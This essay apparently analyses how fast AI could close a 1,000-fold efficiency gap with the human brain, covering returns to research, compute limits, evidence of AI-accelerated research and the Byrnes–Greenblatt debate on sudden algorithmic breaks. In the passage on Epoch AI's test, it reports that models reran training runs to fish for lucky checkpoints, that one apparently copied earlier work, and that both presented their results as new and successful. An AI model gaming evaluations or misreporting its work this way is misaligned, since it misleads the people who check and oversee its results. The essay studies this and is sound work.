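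The simplest correction is to divide the number of years needed at the past rate of progress by the ratio of the new pace to the old. At a threefold yearly improvement, a 1,000-fold gap takes 6.3 years to close. If research runs at five times its past pace, the gap takes about 1.3 years to close.

The pace could also change gradually. If it starts at today's pace and doubles every year, the same gap closes in 2.4 years. If it falls by 10% a year, closing the gap takes 10.3 years. If it halves every year, the gap never closes, because all future progress adds up to only 1.4 years of progress at today's pace.

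### Returns to research effort

Whether the pace rises or falls depends on how much progress a given amount of research buys. The usual measure is the returns to research effort, r, which is a different quantity from the yearly factor in the formula for years at trend. Doubling the total effort ever spent on research multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is 1, efficiency doubles, and if r is 2, it quadruples. With A for efficiency and E for cumulative effort,

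A ∝ E^r

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets those chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so the effort spent each year grows in proportion to A. To double A, the AI researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r), but they work twice as fast as they did one doubling earlier. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, they get longer and the burst fades.

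A 1,000-fold gap is about ten doublings. At five times the past pace of 3-fold a year, the first doubling takes 1.5 months, and the rest depends on r:

| Returns to effort (r) | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22 months | 6.8 years |
| 1 | 1.5 months | 1.3 years |
| 1.5 | 6 days | 7 months |

With r at 0.7, closing the gap takes slightly longer than the 6.3 years it would take at the old trend, even though research starts at five times the old pace. This is because the old trend relied on growing inputs, while here the chips are fixed and only better software adds to the effort.

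Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI's survey of software progress. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in cumulative research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. One correction would raise these estimates and another would lower them. Several estimates assume that efficiency improved 3-fold a year, but Anson Ho's best guess is now 10-fold, which would roughly double r if effort grew as assumed. However, some of the measured progress came from training larger models, and shouldn't be attributed to research effort. The MIT experiments found a gain of 3.5-fold a year along the historical path of growing compute and 1.9-fold with compute held fixed, and using the lower rate would halve r. Either correction alone could move an estimate across the threshold of 1.

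Ho thinks limits on compute will probably prevent a runaway acceleration, but gives a roughly 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. That is five years of progress at Ho's rate of 10-fold a year. Spread evenly over the year, it would close a 1,000-fold gap in about seven months.

Davidson and Houlden reached a similar figure in 2025 using a different method. They simulated the feedback loop many times, varying uncertain inputs such as how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. In roughly 15% of the simulations, the loop produced more than ten years of AI progress in less than one year. Both figures are judgements about a situation nobody has observed. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions behind this debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve them. One useful experiment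 would be to restrict researchers' compute and measure how much their progress slows.

### Diminishing returns and scarce compute

The same formula shows how much of the past trend came from growing effort. If r is 1 and efficiency tripled every year, cumulative effort must also have tripled every year. If yearly effort then stopped growing, the next tenfold gain would take about eight years instead of two, and the one after that about 80. Real progress might not slow so sharply, but a trend measured while research staff was growing quickly doesn't reliably predict how fast a staff of constant size would make progress.

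Compute for experiments is another limit. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and experiment compute matter equally:

pace of progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With compute unchanged, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as much labour, and increasing it fivefold takes 25 times as much. The faster pace also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster than before to maintain that pace.

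Experiments need a lot of compute partly because tests on small models can mislead. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, a change that reduces the memory a transformer needs. In 2019 researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, and saw little benefit. It became important once models grew. The opposite mistake is also common. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

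Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He points out that progress hasn't slowed, even though few groups can now afford a training run at the frontier. Josephson replies that a test on a few hundred H100 chips is small compared with GPT-4's training run but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier.

DeepSeek-V3 is some evidence for Davidson's side. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek managed to compete even though export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Josephson counters that the inventions that helped it most work best in large runs.

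If much past progress depended on growing training runs, as the MIT experiments suggest, efficiency would also improve more slowly once those runs stopped growing. The slowdown may be smaller for gains from data. Ho suggests that AI researchers might make rapid progress just by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, though some of those gains could depend on scale too.

Forethought gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Perhaps each level of compute has its own pool of possible improvements, which researchers can explore only once they have enough compute to notice the benefit. Larger runs would also make improvements easier to find. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and someone testing it at today's scale would almost certainly notice. Forethought also draws an analogy with the human brain,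 which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do calculations that no other primate can.

This is a better reason to expect very capable AI soon than to expect AI to match the brain's efficiency soon. Improvements that researchers discover in large runs narrow the efficiency gap only if they also save compute in smaller runs.

### How much of the research AI can do now

The most direct test is in Epoch AI's report *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026). The report gave AI models a problem that human researchers had recently solved and checked whether the models could find an equally good solution. The human solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

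OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, and no internet access, to try to beat a strong existing method. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

A summary with the same title, by Owen and Bye (2026), adds that Sol scored 35% before the correction for its method's slower training, and that Sol seems to have copied the method from earlier work. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, the models presented the results as new and successful, so a person would have to check everything they produced.

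Newer models did better, but the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. None of them matched the original result, so implementing a known idea was also difficult for them. The experiment covers only one invention, and the models might have done better or worse on another.

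Other tests also find that AI does best where a program can check the answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies with unpublished research questions. Agents did all the engineering, but the questions' original researchers rejected both results. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that need judgement to METR's tests, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard expected of an employee.

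AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster, randomly assigning them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares only two models on one easily measured task, so the gain over working without AI could be larger, and the gain on less measurable work could be smaller.

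The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. METR found that capabilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the change. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

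Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main public measure is Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. It shows a clear acceleration only when it includes unreleased models. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If capabilities grow twice as fast while training compute grows at the same rate, efficiency must be growing more than twice as fast, because it accounts for only part of the growth in capabilities. Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold. Together they add 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Doubling this to 2.35 without faster growth in compute requires 1.65 orders of magnitude from efficiency, about 3.5 times as much as before. If efficiency had been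 growing 10-fold a year, it would need to grow only 2.7 times as fast.

Cotra settles on 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI. Squaring that gives a 4- to 9-fold increase in research labour, or perhaps 10-fold after allowing for ideas having become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

At two to three times the past pace, a gap of 6.3 years at trend would take about two to three calendar years. This is a reasonable fast case, but one company's data from one year can't show how long the faster pace will last. Public data also show some acceleration. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. There was strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, and reasoning models seem to have caused the acceleration.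 Part of it may be temporary, because developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small share of their compute.

The failures on open-ended research suggest another limit. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than five times as fast as before, however quickly AI does the rest. The 1.3-year figure therefore holds only if AI takes over most of the judgement as well as the engineering, and has enough compute for experiments.

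### Room for improvement above the brain

Progress might slow as AI nears the brain's efficiency if the brain is almost as efficient as any learner could be. But Forethought estimates that learning could be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than it is in humans. This is partly because people take in very little data for the size of their brains, spend only a small part of their time on focused study, and could learn from much better material.

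The other reasons concern the brain itself. It has to fit inside a skull and run on energy from food, and people can pool what they know only through language. Evolution found its design by blind search. People also differ widely in how well they learn, which suggests the typical brain is well short of the limit.

The reasons are plausible, but the size of the range is close to guesswork. Davidson and Houlden produced it by asking various people how large each kind of gain might be and adding up the answers. The high estimates came to 14 orders of magnitude, which they reduced to 10 because some gains may overlap. They acknowledge that such gains would be much larger than any on record, since studies of past progress at a fixed level of ability found few reliable examples of more than a 100-fold gain. Technologies do sometimes improve this much. Transistors became about 100 million times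 cheaper between 1969 and 2005, but they started out much further from their limits than the brain may be.

The exact range matters most for extreme scenarios. When Davidson reran the simulations with the upper limit raised from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude above the brain, the chance of more than ten years of progress in under a year rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of more than three years hardly changed.

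It also matters little for reaching parity, unless the limit is very close to the brain. Suppose that methods improve 3-fold a year today and that the pace, in orders of magnitude a year, falls in proportion to the room left. A 1,000-fold gap then takes:

| Room above the brain | Years to parity |
|---|---|
| 10 orders of magnitude | 7.1 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 8.2 |
| 1 order of magnitude | 11.6 |
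| None | never quite closes |

Even the low end of Forethought's range adds only about two years to the 6.3 years at the trend rate. Forethought warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit does.

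## Judging whether closing the gap would continue the trend or break it

The efficiency gap could close through years of ordinary improvements, or one discovery could close most of it within months. Converting the gap into years of progress at the trend rate gives a reasonable forecast of when it will close if progress is gradual, but a poor one if closing it depends on a single discovery. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, partly because they mean different things by a break in the trend.

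### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump in any technology by how many years' worth of progress at the earlier rate it delivered at once. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) classifies a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of 100 years or more as large. A jump is robust if it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

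AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation. Researchers work out how long the new progress would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtract the time that actually passed. If efficiency had been improving r-fold a year and then improves G-fold in T years,

size of jump = log G / log r − T

For a 1,000-fold gain that arrives in one year:

| Earlier rate | Time the gain would have taken | Size of jump | Over ten years? |
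|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times a year | 15.3 years | 14.3 years | yes |
| 3 times a year | 6.3 years | 5.3 years | no |
| 10 times a year | 3.0 years | 2.0 years | no |

The same event is a moderate discontinuity at the rate from small controlled experiments, but not at either rate from released models. To pass the ten-year mark for a moderate discontinuity in a single year, efficiency would have to improve about 140-fold if it had been improving 1.57-fold a year, and about 180,000-fold if it had been improving 3-fold a year. A large discontinuity would require a gain of about 20 orders of magnitude even at the slowest rate, so closing the efficiency gap could not count as one.

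The jump would not be robust either, because nobody has established the earlier rate well enough. The trend in data efficiency is even less certain. A 1,000-fold saving in one year would be a jump of 6.5 years at the faster Atari rate of 2.5 times a year, 13.7 years at the slower Atari rate of 1.6 times a year, and more than 70 years at a rate of 1.1 times a year.

The ten-year threshold suits bridges and ships better than AI. Five years of AI progress in one year would surprise almost everyone but still fall short of the threshold, so the size of the jump is more informative than whether it passes.

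AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, including nuclear weapons, which delivered about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. These figures are upper limits for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

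Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard method for recognising images, was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend, though that trend covered only two years.

Jumps were also more common in features that aren't a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while measures close to a product's main purpose averaged 0.3. None of the jumps in the second group was large, though it included only six trends. Developers have worked hard to reduce training compute, so a sudden jump there would be more surprising than one in data efficiency, which they neglected until recently. The quick gains in the NanoGPT Slowrun fit this pattern.

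The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military payload could make the crossing. Planes had been improving for 16 years, but they didn't affect this record until they could fly far enough. People could have seen the change coming by following aviation, but not by comparing the speeds of ships. The dispute about AI is largely about whether a new kind of learning algorithm would improve in public view for years before it overtook current models, and how much it would still have left to improve at that point.

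### Byrnes's case for a break

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that large language models will never become capable of running a large project, such as founding and growing a company, without human help. He expects a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one the brain uses, to do this. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. People with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for, and nobody knows how the cortex works. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that AI researchers haven't found.

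Byrnes guesses that once an algorithm of this kind had produced its first impressive results, it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that can work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes millions of person-years for the same transition. Byrnes expects the transition to take at most two years, and possibly no time at all if one training run passes both levels.

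Byrnes also guesses that such a system could learn from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, with one-thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so one-thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or one-fiftieth of Forethought's figure for a human lifetime. He bases the guess on his views about which computations the brain performs, and most of his readers have no way to check those views.

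If current methods would need 10^27 FLOP to reach human ability, Byrnes's algorithm would reduce that by a factor of 50,000. If this happened over two years, it would put progress 22 years ahead of the earlier trend if that trend was 1.57 times a year, 7.8 years ahead if it was 3 times, and 2.7 years ahead if it was 10 times. Even this scenario passes AI Impacts' threshold only at the lowest rate. It would still be a break because a small group could do it with cheap hardware and little warning.

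Byrnes expects so little work to remain because of how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models become useful early by imitating text that people wrote, and then find it hard to go far beyond what people know. A brain-like algorithm would have to work things out for itself, as children did when they created Nicaraguan Sign Language with no existing sign language to learn from. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop such an algorithm from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from doing impressive work. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but going well beyond it took little extra work.

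### Do fields quickly reach a ceiling?

Byrnes's case also depends on his view of how research progresses, set out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks that people working on a machine-learning approach soon get close to the best efficiency it allows with the available data and hardware. The opposing view is that every approach has many possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

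Byrnes associates the ceiling view with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018 Christiano guessed that about 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, could nearly match the best results of the day within three years.

If this view is right, the past trend in language models shows one approach nearing its ceiling as data and compute grew, and we could infer little from it about how quickly researchers could improve the next approach. Byrnes thinks the record supports him, though not strongly, because he credits core methods with only about a tenfold gain since the transformer. His own figures also raise a doubt, since researchers took about eight years to achieve that gain, which is longer than he expects the whole transition to superintelligence to take. He replies that a brain-like algorithm would need so little compute that researchers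 could test ideas much faster.

If researchers find the available improvements as quickly as the ceiling view suggests, Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found the brain's algorithm. He makes an exception for entirely new approaches, which he thinks can be hard to discover, but Christiano doesn't accept that exception.

Byrnes points out that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, arrived years after they could have. In 2025 he also gave the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was then unsolved, as an example of a question that might have an elegant answer nobody had found. He expects language models to help in the search for a new learning algorithm, but doubts that they will find it by themselves. His argument is about what happens after the discovery, so it would still apply if they did.

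AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies more generally that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare, so simplicity alone isn't a good reason to expect one. AI Impacts would find the argument from simplicity convincing if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple even among inventions, and simple inventions turned out to cause jumps more often than its research suggests. It considers the question open.

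### Greenblatt's case for continuity

Replying in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt mainly argues that a weaker version of any powerful new method will come first, before researchers know how to make it efficient. Developers could combine that version with language models, so its benefits would show up gradually in existing trends. A new approach might make those trends steeper without producing a sudden jump. He doesn't assume that language models will lead all the way to superintelligence.

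He also expects the first useful version to run on a very large computing cluster. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use far more compute to train a system that could automate much of AI research. This is plausible because a method that needed 1,000 times Forethought's figure for a human lifetime would take 10^27 FLOP, only about twice the compute of Grok 4's training run. A leading company would have a strong reason to use an inefficient version instead of waiting for an efficient one.

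Byrnes anticipated part of this. He accepted that developers will add an ingredient early if it is easy to add, as extra scale or speed might be. But for progress to be gradual, at least one important ingredient has to improve slowly and allow impressive results without allowing superintelligence. He couldn't see what that ingredient would be.

Greenblatt answers that going from 1,000 times less compute-efficient than the brain to parity takes real algorithmic work, and that developers may have to wait for more chips in the meantime. Byrnes thinks researchers who got stuck could draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would quickly make sense once someone understood the brain's algorithm in outline. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, at least before AI can automate AI research. He also doubts that a simple core means quick progress. He estimates that a 30-page guide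 could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing it took many years of research.

They also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks a brain-like algorithm would work better, and become useful sooner, if developers also trained it to imitate good human data with perhaps 10^26 FLOP. Byrnes thinks this would do harm, because a person who hears a confusing remark asks what it means, and would learn less by automatically repeating it. Greenblatt replies that people do learn by imitation, and that developers only need to find some way to use human data, even if the brain's own algorithm has no place for it. Greenblatt's position is stronger, because developers have a lot of human data and would try many ways of combining it with a new method, while Byrnes's example shows only that one crude combination would fail.

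The history of games gives some support to both sides. Greenblatt notes that chess and Go programs took many years to go from matching weak human players to matching the best. From AlphaZero's results, he estimates that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman level, which he counts as a gain of 5.5 standard deviations of human skill, takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute once systems match top experts, so the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much. If larger training runs and better methods together increase effective compute 15-fold a year, that would take about four years.

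Byrnes compares today's language models to the Go programs that came before DeepMind's, and the next approach to DeepMind's programs, which soon surpassed them. Greenblatt points out that this analogy implies a different future from the one Byrnes describes. Under the analogy, language models would already do a large share of human work, and the new approach would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute.

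Greenblatt's argument is convincing about the order of events, since inefficient versions of a technology usually come first. It is weaker on how long each stage lasts, because Byrnes could accept that a weak version comes first and still hold that it comes only a few person-years before the strong one.

The exchange also led Byrnes to study past progress. He asked Greenblatt what language-model developers had improved since 2019, and Greenblatt suggested the DeepSeek-V3 paper but said that much of the information was secret. Byrnes later wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which estimates progress in core methods at about 30% a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap would take 26 years to close. The lower the true rate, the less likely ordinary improvements are to close the gap soon, and the more closing it depends on a discovery.

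### What evolution suggests

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gave another argument for gradual progress. Evolution works by local search, changing a design slightly and keeping the changes that help. The brain's algorithm must therefore consist of many innovations, each useful when it appeared. Researchers who found only some of them should get a partly working system, perhaps one very expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled worker.

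The commenter imagined about 20 such innovations. If they contributed equally to a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency, each would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.4, and researchers would find about three a year if efficiency tripled annually. But the commenter acknowledged that the contributions could be very unequal. If one innovation improved efficiency by a factor of 100 and the other 19 shared the remaining factor of 10, finding the important one would deliver more than four years of progress at once.

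Another commenter compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern steam engine through a series of simpler machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain won't necessarily find its parts in the order evolution added them, so a part they haven't found yet could be one that everything else depends on.

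The same commenter suggested that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental ideas. Evolution then had to supply a larger brain with blood and protect it from cancer, while a researcher would only need to change one number and buy more chips.

Byrnes similarly argued that a half-finished copy of the brain's algorithm might do something, but nothing that language models can't already do. In evolution, a slightly better brain only had to compete with other animals' brains, while a new algorithm has to compete with very capable language models before most people take an interest in it.

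The steam-engine reply shows that gradual evolution doesn't guarantee gradual rediscovery, but it is strongest if researchers are copying the brain without understanding it. Researchers who understand what each part does can build a simpler machine that works, as the early steam engineers did. The first commenter also asked why most of the work should come before the first impressive results. Here Byrnes relies on the algorithm having a simple core, which an algorithm with 20 separate innovations wouldn't have. He replies that the cortex matters far more than the rest of the brain, and that developers already use many of the brain's other methods. But the cortex's six layers could themselves contain several innovations.

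### Closing the gap with known components

The LessWrong essay on sample efficiency argues that closing the gap doesn't require an undiscovered core. Its author thinks fair comparisons remove most of the data gap, and that familiar components could close most of the rest, including world models, such as the one Dreamer 4 practised in, and replay of stored experience. Synthetic data and continual learning after release would also help. Some of these methods have already greatly reduced the data needed in experiments with games and small language models.

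The essay considers other candidates for a missing ingredient and finds none convincing. Researchers have proposed many replacements for Adam, a common rule for adjusting a network's parameters, but companies still use it more than a decade after its invention. The brain's learning rule probably suits living tissue better than computer chips. Evolution also gave people drives such as curiosity, and similar rewards helped the program Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark. Developers would have to rediscover the more specialised drives, and doing so would take more compute.

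Today's language models use few of these components fully. When a model learns from human ratings or from problems with checkable answers, it doesn't practise inside a learned model of the world. Companies have had little need for such a model in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers directly. Nobody has built a world model general enough for everything a language model does, so methods that work in Minecraft may not carry over to language models.

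Byrnes objected that no existing general algorithm learns to drive the way a teenager does. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are still missing, but didn't expect them to look very different from current ones.

A commenter on the essay took a position between the two, suggesting that the components for efficient learning may all exist already, as the ingredients of the transformer did long before anyone combined them. But no leading model combines these components yet, so there is no way to tell when one will. Once someone finds a combination that works, developers could adopt it very quickly, as they did in 2025 when training on problems with checkable answers became a central part of every leading model within about a year. A jump could therefore come from combining old ideas as well as from a new one.

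The known-components argument gives good reason to expect gradual progress in data efficiency but little reason to expect parity in compute, because most of these components save data by using more computation. The essay's author accepts this and thinks that training human-level AI will take at least 1,000 times as much compute as the best consumer card can provide. If the argument is right, AI could learn from as little data as a person but still need far more compute.

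### The transformer as a test case

The transformer is the best available example of a major change in how language models work. Its advantage over the older LSTM was fairly modest in small experiments and grew with compute. In the revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the advantage is about 77-fold at 2017 levels of training compute and 352-fold at 2023 levels. Measured in orders of magnitude, the switch accounts for 72% of the total gains at the 2023 level. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is less even than a smooth trend suggests, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design.

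Whether this was a discontinuity depends on what it interrupted. The study's total gain of 3,360-fold over 11 years averages 2.1 times a year. Leaving out the transformer reduces the total to 9.5-fold and the average to 1.23 times a year. If the 77-fold gain arrived within one year, AI Impacts' formula gives:

| Earlier rate | Size of the transformer's jump |
|---|---|
| 2.1 times a year (transformer included) | 4.9 years |
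| 1.23 times a year (transformer left out) | 20 years |

The lower rate is closer to AI Impacts' method, which compares a jump with the trend before it. But the study didn't measure progress before 2017 directly, and most of its smaller gains came later. Even at the lower rate, the jump shrinks to about 8.5 years if the transformer was worth only a 7-fold increase in compute, as Ho and colleagues estimate.

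Byrnes can point out that a single design change did more than all the other improvements together, and that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating small refinements. The change also looked unremarkable at small scale, so people could have underestimated it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm might even do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones.

Greenblatt can point out that the transformer's advantage grew over many years as companies bought more chips, and people could watch the models improve. It didn't take AI from irrelevance to superintelligence in two years. An annual trend that included the transformer looked fairly smooth because compute was growing steadily. Byrnes's scenario is the opposite because its new algorithm needs very little compute.

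The transformer is therefore good evidence that one invention can deliver many years of progress in efficiency, but weak evidence that a small group could use such an invention to reach superintelligence before anyone else noticed. A future algorithm could differ from it in both respects. One case also can't establish how often such inventions occur. If they occur about once a decade, a trend measured over a shorter period will overstate the long-run rate of progress if it includes one and understate it otherwise.

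### Bouchard's view that no trend is closing the gap

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Byrnes's. According to the LessWrong essay, both think current methods lack something fundamental, but Bouchard infers that human-level AI is far away because nobody knows how to supply what is missing. Bouchard put the chance of human-level AI before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000.

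Bouchard argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data, and that a large collection of slowly learned skills can't replace it. Bouchard estimates that people learn StarCraft II more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar did, even assuming a professional player had spent two-thirds of every day on the game from birth to age 35. Bouchard thinks more data and compute can't make up for slow learning, because many skills leave few records and many situations change too quickly. Bouchard accepts that data efficiency has been improving, but doesn't think it has improved nearly fast enough to close the gap within a decade.

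The measured rates neither confirm nor refute this. A 2,500-fold data gap would take 8.5 years to close at the fastest Atari rate of 2.5 times a year, about 17 years at the slowest, and more than 80 years at the low case for language, 1.1 times a year. Bouchard may well be right about the next ten years if progress in language is closer to the low case. But the Slowrun's quick gains suggest that the low case may understate what researchers can do.

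Other parts of the argument look weaker now. Bouchard wrote that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific or technical field, but AI has since contributed original proofs of major open problems. A model can also do valuable work without learning efficiently. The LessWrong essay argues that this would hold even if AI always needed 100 times as much data as people. In that case, it argues, people would keep an advantage mainly in work that changes faster than models can be retrained.

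It is also hard to infer when people will learn to do something from the fact that nobody knows how to do it yet. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter argued that neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm, so there is no special reason to expect a discovery in the next 5 or 10 years. Another replied that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become affordable. A training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps roughly a lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. The second commenter still gave only about a 20% chance of human-level AI within a decade if current progress fizzled. Byrnes's range in 2025 was 5 to 25 years.

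### Observations that would separate the views

A steady fall in both the data and the compute needed for the same task would be the best evidence that closing the gap would continue the trend. The task and the dataset have to stay fixed, so that larger training runs and better text don't account for the improvement. If efficiency improved about threefold a year for several years, through many separate inventions, closing a 1,000-fold gap would no longer need a special explanation.

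A flat trend would be harder to interpret, because Bouchard and Byrnes would both expect little progress from current methods. They would disagree only about what comes next. Byrnes thinks the important work is happening elsewhere, and he expects the decisive algorithm to look obscure until two years or less before superintelligence. Taking a flat trend as reassurance would be a mistake because the trend could miss that work, just as someone tracking only ships before 1919 would have missed the development of the planes that crossed the Atlantic that year.

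Testing new algorithms at several sizes could give an earlier signal by showing how each one's advantage changes with scale. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by only a factor of 2 at 10^18 FLOP, but its advantage grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. At 10^24 FLOP, it would cut the compute needed by a factor of more than 400. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper curve with models of fewer than 30 million parameters, so a university could run such tests. They would be less useful for an algorithm that did nothing impressive until it was nearly complete.

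Combining partial methods with language models would test the disagreement between Greenblatt and Byrnes more directly. If an early world model or a partial copy of the brain's algorithm makes a language model better at open-ended work, gradual integration becomes more likely. If several such attempts fail and a separate system then overtakes language models, that would favour Byrnes. It would also favour Byrnes if researchers could turn a theory of the cortex into a program that can do things no existing program can. Byrnes notes that current theories have produced only toy simulations.

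The first new system to do valuable work that language models can't would be especially informative. Greenblatt would expect it to need a large cluster, to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and to need considerable further research to become efficient. Byrnes would expect it to need a few chips and almost no further work. If a new approach still fit Greenblatt's description after hundreds of researchers had spent several years trying to improve it, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years for the remaining work.

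Evidence from language models could also settle part of the question. Byrnes's standard for human-level AI is a system that can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. If a language model met that standard, his main premise would be wrong, even if the model had learned far less efficiently than a person.
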